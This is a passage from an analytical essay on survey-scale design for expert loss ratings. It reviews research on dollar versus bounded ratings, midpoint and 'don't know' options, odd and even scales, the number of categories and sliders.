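If ranges and numbers influence ratings this much, one alternative is to ask for amounts. The best-known comparison of the two methods is *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998). It studied punitive damages, which a US court orders a defendant to pay as punishment, in addition to compensating the victim.

Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997, *Assessing Punitive Damages*) recruited 899 adults from the voter rolls of a Texas county and gave each ten short accounts of people whom a company's product had injured. There were 28 versions of the accounts. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and a second rated how severely to punish it, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group set an amount in dollars.

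The participants never deliberated, so the researchers simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random and taking the median. They did this repeatedly for all 28 cases, with new juries each time, and measured how well the results of one round correlated with those of another. The typical correlation was 0.87 for outrage, 0.89 for punishment and only 0.42 for dollars. Increasing the juries to 30 members raised the correlation for dollars to 0.80.

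The low figure for dollars does not mean that people disagreed about which cases were worse. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, calculated how much of the variation in individual answers came from differences between the cases, as opposed to differences between people and random noise:

| Answer | Share of variation due to the case | Same, after ranking each person's answers |
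|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 29% | 42% |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 49% | 58% |
| Punitive damages in dollars | 6% | 51% |

Taking logarithms of the dollar amounts raised their share from 6% to 42%. The participants often agreed on the ratios between cases but started from different base amounts. In the laboratory, psychologists avoid this problem by giving everyone a modulus, a reference item with a fixed value ("call this tone 10"). Without one, two people can agree completely about two cases even though one gives them 10 and 25 and the other gives them 200 and 500. A bounded scale with words at both ends supplies common reference points and limits how far a single answer can move the average.

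### What a bounded scale leaves out

The ratings were steadier partly because they did not reflect company size. Participants set damages of about $1,010,000 on average for large companies and $526,000 for medium-sized ones, but company size had no significant effect on their ratings of outrage or punishment. In one case with severe harm, the simulated juries gave a large company a punishment rating of 5.14 and a medium-sized one 5.03. The median awards were $2 million against the large company and $900,000 against the medium-sized one.

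This is a serious omission for a regulator who needs to know how much a failure would cost. When two experts both mark "severe" on a scale without amounts, one may have $30 million in mind and the other $300 million. Each has chosen a base amount, as the jurors did, but the form doesn't record it.

Sunstein and colleagues suggest having jurors rate the punishment, then converting the rating into dollars with a formula fitted to a large sample of the public. In the typical case, this predicted the public's median award with less than half the error of juries that set dollars directly. Exxon funded the study, which argues for taking the choice of dollar amounts away from juries. The method works because the study defined the public's median award as the right answer. The size of a loss is a matter of fact, however, and the median of a large group of experts could be badly wrong about it.

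That difference also limits the case against asking experts for amounts. There is no correct sum for outrage, so the choice of a base amount is largely arbitrary. But if one expert expects a loss of $30 million and another expects $300 million, they disagree about payment systems, and the analyst should want to know that. The experiment is good evidence that raw averages of dollar answers are unstable, but much weaker evidence that experts should give ratings instead, because taking logarithms removed most of the instability.

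### Spreading answers over the scale

The television experiments suggest that people learn from the range. A second explanation for effects of this kind concerns how people hand out the available ratings. In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory, according to which a person's rating of an item depends on the other items under judgment. The rating is a compromise between two tendencies:

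*J* = *w* · *R* + (1 − *w*) · *F*

*J* is the rating as a fraction of the scale, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. *R* is the item's position between the smallest and largest items, (*S* − *S*min)/(*S*max − *S*min), where *S* is how large the item seems. *F* is its position in the ranking, (rank − 1)/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of items and the smallest has rank 1. The weight *w* is often close to one half. The first term represents people's tendency to stretch the scale to fit the extremes, and the second their tendency to use all parts of the scale about equally often. Similarly, experts who spread probabilities over categories tend towards equal shares.

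Suppose the payment expert rates five hazards from 1 to 5 on a scale with no printed amounts, one of them the $30 million failure. If equal ratios of money seem like equal steps to her and *w* is one half, the theory gives these ratings for the same failure:

| Other losses on the list | *R* | *F* | Rating of the $30 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, $3 million, $10 million, $1 billion | 0.49 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
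| $1 million, $100 million, $300 million, $1 billion | 0.49 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| $1 million, $3 million, $10 million, $1 trillion | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.0 |

Replacing two mild hazards with two serious ones lowers the rating by a full level, even though the extremes of the list stay the same. This is not necessarily an error, because ratings that spread out are useful if the regulator only wants to rank the hazards on one list. They cause problems when someone compares ratings from different lists or reads a 3 as a particular amount.

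The theory can't explain the result with the doctors, who marked nothing on the patients' forms and so had no answers to spread over the scale. The idea that people read the range as information fits it better. But the punitive damages study has a pattern that looks like spreading. Every participant first judged one case alone and then nine others. Ratings of cases judged alone tended towards the middle of the scale, while serious cases seemed more serious, and mild ones milder, when people judged them alongside others.

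Ratings also depend on the kinds of items on the list. Kahneman and colleagues point out that people call a bald eagle big and a subcompact car small because they compare each with others of its kind. In one of their studies, 100 museum visitors rated the importance of two problems from 0 to 6. A rise in a type of cancer among the elderly got 3.24 when it came first and 4.26 when it followed a question about damage to coral reefs. The rating for the reefs hardly changed (3.78 when first, 3.62 when second). Visitors apparently saw the cancer as a minor health problem until they compared it with an environmental problem.

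Dollar answers can shift in the same way. Among 114 people who set punitive damages, those who saw only one of two cases gave a median of $5 million for a business fraud or $2 million for a serious injury to a child. Those who saw both cases gave medians of $0.5 million for the fraud and $2.5 million for the injury. So asking for a dollar amount doesn't prevent the shift when the amount expresses an attitude. An expert estimating a financial loss is estimating an actual quantity, so her answer should depend less on the other cases she sees.

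### How far apart people place the categories

An analyst who averages ratings assumes that respondents see the steps between numbers as equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026, first posted 2025) tested this assumption in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* by surveying 1,127 adults in the United States and Britain. Respondents rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, then moved a marker for each number along a line so that the distances between markers matched what they had meant when they answered. The two end markers were fixed, and the others started in random positions.

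The researchers measured unevenness as the standard deviation of the ten gaps divided by its largest possible value. This index is 0 if all gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole line. In their preferred analysis, which covers the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average was 0.174 (95% confidence interval 0.161 to 0.187). They therefore rejected equal spacing but called the departure mild. About 36% of respondents said they had wanted equal gaps.

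On an 11-point scale, where the average gap is 10% of the line, an index of 0.174 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points in gap width, so one gap could easily be twice as wide as another. Random placement gives an index of about 0.3, so 0.174 indicates more unevenness than "mild" may suggest. Some of the unevenness could come from the difficulty of the task, because other methods mostly gave lower figures, between 0.12 and 0.17.

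Uneven spacing affects some conclusions more than others. Kaiser and Lepinteur re-ran published research on wellbeing under different spacings. With about as much unevenness as they had measured, they could reverse the direction of roughly 25% of the estimated effects, but almost none of those that were statistically significant at the 5% level. The relative sizes of effects were much more sensitive to spacing. This suggests that uneven spacing in loss ratings will usually not reverse a clear difference between the averages for two hazards, but it may undermine a claim that one is "twice as severe" as the other.

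Even if the steps on a scale were equally spaced, the amounts they stand for would be unknown, because each step could add the same sum to the loss or multiply it by the same factor. In one of the study's checks, respondents rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in actual units, which showed how much height each step stood for. An analyst could similarly ask experts to rate past disasters of known cost on the same scale as the new hazard, to see what amount they attach to each level.

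### Experts and losses without precedent

Experts usually know more about their subject than survey respondents know about their television habits, and this knowledge weakens the influence of the range. An engineer who has records of 50 similar failures can ignore the scale designer's guess about what is typical. If a loss has no precedent, she has much less evidence to weigh against that guess, like the doctors, who had years of experience but no firm standard for the question they were asked.

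The effect on an estimate could be large. Suppose the payment expert's evidence points to $30 million, but she gives one fifth of the weight, on a logarithmic scale, to the amount in the middle of the form because she takes it to be typical. If that amount is $3 million, her estimate falls to about $19 million. If it is $3 billion, her estimate rises to about $75 million. The weight of one fifth is invented, and the experiments with television viewers and doctors did not measure the weight for experts judging losses. A survey that changes its scale between years, as the World Economic Forum's survey of global risks has done, can therefore report a change in severity when opinions have stayed the same.

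Printing amounts beside the levels removes the guesswork about what the words mean and much of the reason to spread ratings over the scale, but it also shows experts what the designer expects. DeCastellarnau passes on the advice to match the categories to the known distribution in the population, so that the middle is the norm. A designer can look up that distribution for television viewing, but for a failure that has never happened, the amount in the middle is the designer's guess, and the expert may take it for evidence.

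## Experiments on the middle category and on scales without one

An expert who chooses the midpoint of a loss scale may expect a moderate loss or may have no idea how large the loss will be. Survey researchers have tried to tell these answers apart by asking people why they chose the midpoint, and by removing it to see what they choose instead.

### Reasons people give for a middle answer

Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle alternatives revisited*, report on interviews with 3,113 adults in Britain. Each person answered one of three questions: how satisfied they were with the European Commission, how important it was for Britain to lead in nanotechnology, or whether the advantages of genetically modified foods outweighed the dangers. Each question had five answers, with a "neither/nor" option in the middle, such as "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied". Interviewers asked everyone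 who chose the middle option whether they had no opinion or had one that was "right in the middle". People who rejected both explanations gave a reason in their own words, and coders sorted these reasons into the same two groups where they could.

| Question | People who chose the middle | Had no opinion | Had a middle opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 312 | 79% | 18% |
| Nanotechnology | 125 | 84% | 13% |
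| GM foods | 289 | 69% | 26% |

About three quarters of the 726 middle answers meant that the person had no opinion. This share is high partly because the researchers deliberately chose subjects that few people think about. The follow-up question may also have raised it, since someone with a weak, moderate view could easily agree that they "don't really have an opinion".

Sturgis and his co-authors call these answers hidden "don't knows" and attribute them to embarrassment. The printed answer card didn't list "don't know", but interviewers accepted it if someone said it. Of the people who openly said they didn't know about the European Commission, 30% were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 46% of those who hid it behind a middle answer. For GM foods and interest in science, the figures were 24% and 36%. People who feel they ought to have an opinion apparently find it harder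 to admit that they have none.

This result counts against a better-known explanation, which the survey researcher Jon Krosnick calls satisficing. In his account, people who lean one way choose the middle to avoid the effort of working out their answer. If that were the main reason, middle answers that don't reflect an opinion should be most common among people who care least about the subject.

Nobody has repeated this comparison with experts rating losses, but saying "I don't know" could well embarrass them more than it embarrasses members of the public asked about nanotechnology. A regulator invites the payment expert because she is supposed to know about payment systems.

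Lindgren, Lundmark and Martinsson (2019), in *Reasons for choosing the midpoint in response scales*, used an open question, so respondents gave their reasons in their own words. They asked 9,056 members of a Swedish online panel about two proposals, one to raise unemployment benefits and one to increase the number of wolves in Sweden. They counted a middle answer as genuine if the person had mixed feelings or wanted to keep things as they were. On wolves, 27% of those who chose the middle gave purely genuine reasons, and 61% gave only other reasons, such as not knowing enough or not caring. On unemployment benefits, 35% gave purely genuine reasons.

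In a follow-up experiment, the same researchers asked people to explain their answer, whichever one they had chosen. Among those who chose the middle on wolves, 48% mentioned a lack of knowledge, compared with no more than 4% among those who chose any other answer. The advice to read a middle score as a sign of uncertainty depends on this comparison, which supports it well here. However, the coding was still preliminary, and the gap probably overstates the difference in knowledge, because people who have taken a side will explain why they took it and have little reason to mention what they don't know.

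A middle answer can also mean "it depends". Kankaraš and Capecchi (2024), in *Neither agree nor disagree*, cite evidence that people use the middle this way on personality questionnaires, when a statement is true of them in some situations and false in others. The payment expert could be in the same position, because a week-long failure would cost much more in December than in February, and more if cash machines stopped working too. If the form doesn't specify the month or whether cash machines still work, a 3 may be her average over several scenarios. She could have rated each of them with some confidence, so a more precise scenario would solve this problem and a "don't know" option would not.

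### Whether a "don't know" option empties the middle

The obvious remedy for hidden "don't knows" is to print "don't know" on the form. Experiments in three countries compared forms with and without it. The table gives middle answers as a share of all answers, including "don't know":

| Question | Middle answers without the option | With the option |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Britain | 25% | 24% |
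| GM foods, Britain | 28% | 25% |
| Number of wolves, Sweden | 41% | 28% |
| Unemployment benefits, Sweden | 22% | 19% |
| 20 questions on student participation, Austria | 35% | 20% |

In Britain, offering a "don't know" option did little to reduce the share of middle answers that meant "no opinion". Sturgis and colleagues put two of their questions to a new sample of 2,084 people and showed half of them a card that included "don't know". On the question about the European Commission, the option raised "don't know" answers from 24% to 31%, but the increase came from people who would otherwise have said that they were satisfied or dissatisfied. The share of middle answers that meant "no opinion" was 80% without the option and 74% with it. On the question about GM foods, the shares were 72% and 69%.

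In the Swedish study, 61% of those who chose the middle on wolves without the option gave only reasons that had nothing to do with a middle position, compared with 54% when the option was available. Lindgren and colleagues conclude that the option reduces the problem less than many believe. But it also reduced the number of people explaining a middle answer, from 1,103 to 731. The number giving only such reasons therefore fell by two fifths, from about 670 to about 395, and most of this improvement doesn't show in the percentages.

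In the Austrian experiment, 1,282 university students each received one of four forms. Every form had four levels of satisfaction, from "not satisfied at all" to "very satisfied", plus a middle category, a "don't know" option, both or neither. Students who had a middle category but no "don't know" option chose the middle for about seven of the 20 questions. Students who had both options chose it for about four, so many people who mark the middle would prefer to say "don't know". Adding a middle category changed the share of "don't know" answers by only one to three percentage points, which means that people who say "don't know" are not looking for a middle. The "don't know" option also made more difference among students who had not voted in student elections, who presumably knew less about the subject.

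The way people answered might explain why the option worked better in Sweden and Austria. The British respondents spoke to an interviewer in person, while the Swedes and Austrians filled in a form online. If people choose the middle to save face, a printed "don't know" should help most when nobody is watching. This is only a conjecture, because the three experiments also differed in their subjects and samples. If it is right, a "don't know" option would do more on a private form than in a workshop where experts announce their ratings to colleagues.

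Experts may also be more willing than the public to use the option, at least in private, since the specialists on flame retardants asked for one themselves. On a panel whose members cover different fields, the wording "out of my expertise" lets an expert decline a question without admitting ignorance of her own subject.

### Fifty-fifty answers

When people estimate a probability between 0% and 100%, answers of exactly 50%, the midpoint, are often more common than the frequency of nearby answers would suggest. The psychologists Wändi Bruine de Bruin and Baruch Fischhoff traced part of this excess to the phrase "fifty-fifty", which people often use to mean that they have no idea rather than that the event is as likely as not. The excess was smaller when people answered on a printed numerical scale than when they had to produce a number without one.

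This explanation only partly applies to severity ratings. No everyday phrase turns "I have no idea how much it would cost" into "50 out of 100", so a spike at the centre of a severity slider probably has other causes. The problem does arise if the form asks for the probability that a loss exceeds some amount. The payment expert would give a 50% chance of a loss above $30 million, because that is her median. A colleague with no idea, who considers all five levels of the invented scale equally likely, would give about the same answer. If the form also asked about losses above $1 billion, she would say 1% and he would say 20%.

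### The middle as the typical case

People may choose the middle of a scale because they take it to mean the typical case, not because they lack knowledge. Many 3s on a list would then show that an expert sees the hazards as similar.

Roger Tourangeau and two colleagues tested a visual version of this idea in the United States in 2004. Their questions had five answers, from "far too much" to "far too little", with "about the right amount" in the middle. One version of the form listed "don't know" and "no opinion" directly below these, so the visual centre of the seven lines was "too little". Answers shifted towards "too little" compared with a version that set the last two options apart with a gap or a line. Some respondents had apparently used the centre of the list as a reference point, regardless of its label.

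In a later experiment in Germany, 4,679 members of an online panel rated statements about their own personality on five-point scales, again with "don't know" either attached to the list or set apart. The placement made almost no difference to the answers, whether the scale was bipolar, running from "completely applicable" to "completely inapplicable", or unipolar.

The German result is weaker evidence than its sample size suggests. With only one extra option, the attached list had six lines and no single central line, so there was little to mislead respondents. People also know their own personality fairly well, so they have less need of a cue. Even so, an option's position on the page seems unlikely to matter much for loss ratings. The amounts on the scale probably matter more, given their influence in the television experiments.

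The German respondents also chose the middle more often on the unipolar scale than on the bipolar one. The middle was labelled "it depends" on the unipolar scale and "neither/nor" on the bipolar one, so the wording may explain some of the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a loss scale by what is normal for opinion polls, because a unipolar scale may get more middle answers even if everyone uses it properly.

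None of these experiments tested which reading applies, but an analyst could do so by changing the other hazards on the list. Adding worse hazards should lower a mark of 3 if experts chose it because the hazard seemed typical, but leave it unchanged if they chose it because they knew nothing about the hazard.

### Where people go when the middle disappears

Kankaraš and Capecchi had 1,606 Americans answer the same personality questions twice, once with five options and once with the neutral option removed. More than 90% of those who had chosen "neither agree nor disagree" moved to "agree" or "disagree", and the rest chose one of the extremes. Kankaraš and Capecchi take this as a sign that most people use the neutral option properly.

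The figure would probably be just as high if many of these people didn't know the answer, because one of the two central options would be their best choice too. Both accounts predict a move to the nearest option, so the experiment can't be used to choose between them. In stronger evidence from the same research, the neutral answers were noisiest on questions about honesty (lying, cheating and stealing) and about treating others well. Kankaraš and Capecchi suggest that a minority of people use the neutral option on these questions to avoid an answer that would make them look bad.

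When a scale has no middle category, the people who would have chosen it do not necessarily divide evenly between the two sides. In the Kankaraš and Capecchi experiment, people whose first answer had been neutral tended to choose the same side as most other respondents when rating themselves on a trait. The Austrian students apparently chose the lower side more often than the upper. On two of the three sets of questions, those without a middle category were more likely to choose the level just below the centre, even after the researchers excluded the other students' middle answers. MeasuringU, a research consultancy, found a slight shift in the other direction, with averages about 1.5% higher on even-numbered scales. Only two of its 32 comparisons were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold.

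Removing the middle category often makes little difference to averages over many people. It could make more difference to a loss rating, because the designer decides where the two central categories meet. On the four-level version of the invented scale, they meet at about $32 million. If most estimates were near $20 million, the panel would appear to lean towards a small loss, even though no one's estimate had changed.

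### Whether the answers get better or worse

*Middle Alternatives and Measurement Validity* (Wang and Krosnick, 2020) is the most relevant test of data quality. It used six telephone surveys to compare questions with and without a middle option. Removing the middle option made the data worse for questions that asked people to compare two things and had "about equally" in the middle, and for questions with "fair" in the middle. Removing it never improved the data for a variety of unipolar questions, the type used to rate loss severity.

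They found that a follow-up question slightly improved the data on questions with "neither good nor bad" in the middle, though the improvement was only marginally significant. The follow-up asked whether the person leaned one way or was genuinely in the middle. Sturgis and colleagues describe an earlier study by Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas, which found no significant gain from a similar follow-up. Malhotra and his colleagues concluded that people who choose the middle belong there. Sturgis and colleagues point out that this conclusion only rules out a concealed leaning. People who choose the middle may still have no opinion at all, in which case a follow-up would not reveal a leaning.

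A randomised trial in Norway comes closest to a severity scale. Østerås, Gulbrandsen and colleagues (2008), in *A randomised comparison of a four- and a five-point scale version*, sent a questionnaire to 6,108 residents of one municipality, and 3,325 returned it. It asked how much difficulty they had had with 39 everyday activities, such as climbing stairs or remembering things. A computer had assigned each person to one of two scales:

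| Four levels | Five levels |
|---|---|
| No difficulty | No difficulty |
| Some difficulty | Mild difficulty |
| | Moderate difficulty |
| Much difficulty | Much difficulty |
| Could not do it | Could not do it |

People who used the five-level scale left fewer questions blank (2.6% against 3.3%), perhaps because they found it easier to choose a suitable answer. Their answers to related questions were also more consistent. On the questions about sitting, for example, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.74 with five levels and 0.66 with four. But the total scores from the two versions correlated about equally well with an outside measure, people's reported ability to work (0.57 with five levels and 0.56 with four).

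Both scales included "much difficulty", but fewer people chose it on the five-level version for 24 of the 39 activities. Apparently some people with moderate difficulty had rounded up to "much" when "moderate" was missing. Fewer people also reported no difficulty. For remembering things, the share fell from 64% to 55%, perhaps because "mild" describes a smaller problem than "some". The trial is a weak test of the middle category because the researchers added one level and reworded another at the same time. They attribute most of the better agreement to the larger number of options.

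### The evidence on odd and even scales

Almost every comparison of scales with and without a middle category has the same flaw, because removing the middle of a five-level scale also reduces the number of levels. *Strongly agree*, a University at Buffalo release from 2019, describes an experiment designed to separate the two effects. The psychologist Leonard Simms and his team gave a personality questionnaire to more than 1,300 students, pairing each scale that had an even number of options with the scale that had one more (two with three, four with five, and so on). Precision varied with the number of options, not with whether that number was odd. It was poorer on the scales with two to five options and did not improve beyond six.

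The evidence that odd-numbered scales are better in general is sometimes weaker than it appears. Janelt, Altmann and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the German Emotional Contagion Scale*, say that a recent meta-analysis found higher reliability (how consistent a measurement is) and validity (whether it measures what it should) for odd-numbered scales. The work they cite, *Number of Response Options, Reliability, Validity, and Potential Bias* by Kusmaryono, Wijayanti and Maharani (2022), is a narrative review of 60 papers and doesn't combine their results statistically, as a meta-analysis would. Only 10% of the papers used an even number of options, so about six could be compared with the other 54. Kusmaryono and colleagues favour odd numbers, especially seven, but recommend six options for researchers who want respondents to take a side.

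Janelt and colleagues' own data show only a small difference between four and five options. On a measure of how readily people catch the emotions of others, Cronbach's alpha was 0.69 for 195 people, mostly students, who used four options, and 0.77 for 442 nurses who used five. It was 0.75 in a third group, again mostly students, who also used five. The groups differed in more than the scale, and Janelt and colleagues say that these data don't make four options a fundamentally bad choice.

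A meta-analysis of 706 reliability tests from 30 studies found that adding a neutral midpoint to a bipolar scale made answers more reliable. The survey company Researchscape quotes the summary in its article *The case for 5 point unipolar scales*. Unipolar scales did best with five points, also an odd number, but the summary mentions the benefit of a midpoint only for bipolar scales. Sturgis and colleagues, however, report that Duane Alwin, who analysed a large pool of survey questions, found three-point scales less reliable than two-point ones and no real difference between four points and five.

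Reliability is a doubtful guide to the accuracy of loss ratings. An expert who marks the middle category whenever she has no idea will give the same answer each time. On a four-level scale, which has no middle, she may mark 2 one day and 3 the next, and so appear less reliable although she knows just as much. Most of these studies also add the answers to many questions into one score, so errors in single answers partly cancel out, but an expert usually rates each hazard only once. Kankaraš and Capecchi cite a study in which a middle category made answers to single questions less stable, even though it improved the coherence of the questions taken together.

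### When an even number is worth having

An even-numbered scale works as its supporters intend when people have a leaning they would rather not show, as with the questions about honesty. An expert could be in a similar position if she works for the company whose losses she is rating, or if a high rating would bring her colleagues unwelcome regulation. Without a middle category, she has to choose a side, and her answer may reveal a leaning that a 3 would have hidden. The evidence that neutral respondents tend to side with the majority also suggests that some forced answers contain real information.

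But an expert who wants to avoid trouble can also choose the option just below the centre. It may serve her as well as the middle did, and it will look like a considered judgment that the loss would be small. Removing the middle category doesn't give her a reason to be candid. Keeping her answers confidential would address her motive more directly.

In an opinion poll, the two sides are for and against, and people who lean even slightly towards opposite sides differ in kind. A loss scale has no such division. On the four-level version of the invented scale, taking a side only means saying whether the loss would be above or below $32 million. This is useful if a decision depends on that amount, for example because the regulator has set it aside to cover the loss, but the regulator would then learn more by asking how likely the loss is to exceed $32 million.

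### From "neither" to "moderate"

The high rates of hidden "don't knows" come from scales whose middle option is "neither". Someone with no opinion of the European Commission can truthfully answer that she is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with it, but an expert who has no idea of the loss can't truthfully choose "Moderate: $10 million to $100 million", which is a claim about its size. In older experiments that Sturgis and colleagues describe, the middle option also stated a position, such as keeping the law "the same as now". Offering it lowered the share of "don't know" answers by only about two percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant. A middle category with an amount printed beside it should therefore attract fewer uninformed answers than the British figures suggest.

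The older experiments offer only limited reassurance, because people in them could say "don't know" and interviewers would record it. Many loss forms accept only a level, so an expert without an opinion has to mark one, and she will probably choose one near the centre.

Suppose ten experts rate a hazard whose true cost is above $1 billion. Four have good evidence of this. The other six have no idea and mark the central level of the scale or, if the scale has two, choose between them at random.

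| Form | Typical marks | Panel median |
|---|---|---|
| Five levels | six 3s, four 5s | 3 |
| Four levels | three 2s, three 3s, four 4s | 3 |
| Five levels and "don't know", which half of the uninformed experts use | three 3s, four 5s | 5 |

With five levels and no other option, the uninformed majority pulls the median down to "moderate". The four-level scale spreads their marks over two categories, but the median is still one level too low. In this example the "don't know" option corrects the median even though only half of those who should use it do. The Swedish result, a drop of two fifths, suggests that half is optimistic but not unreasonable. If only two of the six used it, the remaining four 3s and four 5s would give a median of 4.

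## Experiments on the number of categories and on sliders

With more categories, an expert rounds her judgment less. But with too many, she cannot tell neighbouring options apart, and her choice between them is partly random.

On a 100-point line, the rounding error (category width divided by √12) is 5.8 points with five categories, 2.9 with ten and 0.3 with a hundred. Experiments are needed to measure how much noise a finer scale adds.

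### What reliability measures

Survey researchers usually compare scales by their reliability, the share of the variation in answers that would appear again if people answered afresh:

reliability = *V*stable / (*V*stable + *V*random)

If stable differences between people have a variance of 80 and random error has a variance of 20, the reliability is 0.8. Researchers often judge validity by correlating the answers with a related measure, as the Norwegian trial of difficulty scales did with people's ability to work.

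The stable part of people's answers includes their habits in using the scale. Suppose two experts hold identical views about ten hazards, but one always marks 20 points higher on a slider. She would do the same next month, so the reliability formula counts the gap as a real difference between the two. A format that gives people more room for such habits can raise reliability without making the answers more accurate.

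### A simulation in which finer scales do harm

In *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025) simulated respondents who each had a true score *θ*, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each respondent perceived this score with a random error of standard deviation *σ* and chose the category that contained the perceived value. The category boundaries were evenly spaced between −2 and 2. The researchers varied the number of categories from 2 to 100 and measured how well the answers correlated with the true scores.

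When the error *σ* was the same for every scale, the correlation rose steeply up to about four to six categories and levelled off somewhere between five and ten. Sun and colleagues consider a constant error unrealistic, so they also ran simulations in which the error grew in proportion to the number of categories *k* (*σ* = *ck*). For each value of *c*, reliability peaked at a particular number of categories and then fell.

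A short calculation comes close to their results. Each category is 4/*k* wide, so the variance of the total error is roughly (*ck*)² + (4/*k*)²/12. The noise term grows with *k* and the rounding term shrinks, and their sum is smallest when *k* is about 1.07/√*c*:

| *c* | Error with 20 categories | Best number, by the formula | Best number, in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.5 | 6.8 | 7 |
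| 0.05 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4 |

The best number of categories therefore depends almost entirely on *c*, which the researchers chose and did not measure. They say that a different pattern of error would give different best numbers. With three questions instead of one, the answers tracked the true scores better, but the best number stayed the same.

Sun and colleagues expect error to grow with the number of categories because of a thought experiment. A person who can reliably tell 1 from 2 on a five-point scale may be unable to do so on a scale of 20 or 100 points. But this would happen even if the error stayed the same size, because the points are closer together. An expert who can't tell 62 from 63 and guesses will be off by about one point. Extra categories do harm only if they make the judgment itself worse, for example by tiring or confusing people. Sun and colleagues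 suggest both mechanisms, and both are plausible, but they assumed the harm in their simulation, so the simulation can't show that it occurs.

In an American experiment reported in *Are Sliders Too Slick for Surveys?*, Buskirk, Saunders and Michaud (2015) asked people twice in a short survey how satisfied they were with their car insurer, once with buttons and once with a slider. Among the 3,190 who answered both times, the two answers matched exactly for 80% of those with five categories and 56% of those with 11. The noise still seems to have been about equal on the two scales. If 11 categories divide the same line, each is less than half as wide, so random shifts of the same size should cause about 2.2 times as many mismatches. That would raise the mismatches from 20% to 43%, and the actual figure was 44%. The comparison is crude, because the shorter scale had a label on every point and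 the longer one only at the ends, and people may have remembered their first answer.

### Ten formats in Taiwanese schools

Yang, Sung and Chou (2026) made the most detailed recent comparison with real respondents in *How continuous is continuous enough?*. They gave 3,434 pupils in Taiwan, with an average age of 13.7, a test that measured six kinds of career interest with ten questions each. The study compared ten response formats, from a five-point scale to a continuous line. Each class answered the same questions in two or three formats, and neighbouring groups shared a format so that the researchers could link the results.

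Averaging the six reliability figures for each format gives the following:

| Format | Average reliability |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.72 |
| 7 points | 0.80 |
| 9 points | 0.83 |
| 11 points | 0.83 |
| 13 points | 0.81 |
| 20 points | 0.83 |
| 101 points | 0.87 |
| Continuous line | 0.88 |

Yang and colleagues estimate that the gains slow down at 7.6 options, with a standard error of 0.3. The estimate is less precise than it sounds, because no pupil used a scale with six or eight options. Reliability was flat between 9 and 20 points, then higher again for the two finest formats.

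Reduced rounding does not easily explain that last rise. The researchers ran a simulation that rounded continuous answers into categories and added no further noise. For a test of 11 questions and 200 people, reliability was 0.840 with five options, 0.848 with seven, 0.851 with nine and 0.856 on a continuous line. Going from nine options to a continuous line raised reliability by 0.005 in the simulation and by 0.05 among the pupils, ten times as much. The gain from five to seven options was also about ten times as large among the pupils as in the simulation.

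Rounding alone can't explain the gap between the coarse and fine formats. Differences between classes could explain part of it, since different pupils used the two kinds of format. Personal habits could also explain some of it, if a pupil who tends to drag the handle far to the right does so on all ten questions. The study didn't measure such habits or compare the answers with an outside measure, so it can't show whether the finest formats captured more about the pupils' interests.

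Yang and colleagues argue that earlier researchers underestimated sliders by cutting continuous answers into categories before analysing them. This may partly explain why the literature disagrees so much. DeCastellarnau found studies that support five to seven points, seven to ten, and 11, and others that found no difference. For questions that ask directly about the thing being rated, as a loss question does, some studies found that more points helped, up to somewhere between seven and 11. But Duane Alwin, whom she cites, found that four points improved reliability on unipolar scales.

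### Scales that people choose for themselves

The best number of categories may differ from person to person. *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* (Kutscher and Eid, 2024) reports a survey that recruited 7,042 online workers in the United States and asked how far they agreed with eight statements about their wellbeing, such as "I lead a purposeful and meaningful life". Each person first used a randomly assigned scale with 4, 6 or 11 points, then later in the survey chose one of the three scales and rated the same statements again. Of the 6,836 people analysed, 46% chose six points, 30% chose 11 and 24% chose four.

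The researchers fitted a statistical model that sorts people by how they use a scale. "Ordinary" users came closest to using the categories as intended. For them, each category was the most likely answer over some range of wellbeing. Others mostly marked the ends of the scale or kept to a narrow part of it near the top.

| Scale | Ordinary users, assigned scale | Ordinary users, chosen scale | Model-based reliability, assigned scale | Model-based reliability, chosen scale |
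|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 46% | 58% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 6 points | 42% | 58% | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 11 points | 40% | 55% | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Even the ordinary users who had picked the 11-point scale distinguished only about seven of its categories, and the others used fewer. An 11-point scale can therefore amount to a seven-point scale for one person and a three-point scale for another, and the analyst can't tell which from a single rating.

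The reliability figures in the table come from the model that adjusts for differences in how people use the scale. McDonald's omega, a more common coefficient, doesn't adjust for these differences, and it was between 0.90 and 0.93 for every version. Someone who always marks the ends of the scale will give consistent answers to all eight statements, and omega includes that consistency in the questionnaire's reliability. The gap between the two coefficients doesn't measure the effect of such habits exactly, because the coefficients are defined differently.

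With assigned scales, the model-based reliability rose with the number of points, but validity fell. The correlation between wellbeing and self-esteem was 0.50 with four points, 0.45 with six and 0.41 with 11, and the correlation between wellbeing and people's confidence in solving problems fell from 0.41 to 0.33. This doesn't prove that the longer scales measured wellbeing less well. People rated their self-esteem on five points and their confidence on four, so a tendency to answer short scales in similar ways may have raised the correlations for the four-point version.

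The chosen scales did better partly because they suited people, but everyone used them second, after rating the same statements. Letting experts choose their scales would also make a panel's ratings harder to combine. If one expert marks 5 out of 6 and another marks 8 out of 11, the analyst can combine the marks only if both forms show what amounts the points stand for.

### Sliders against buttons

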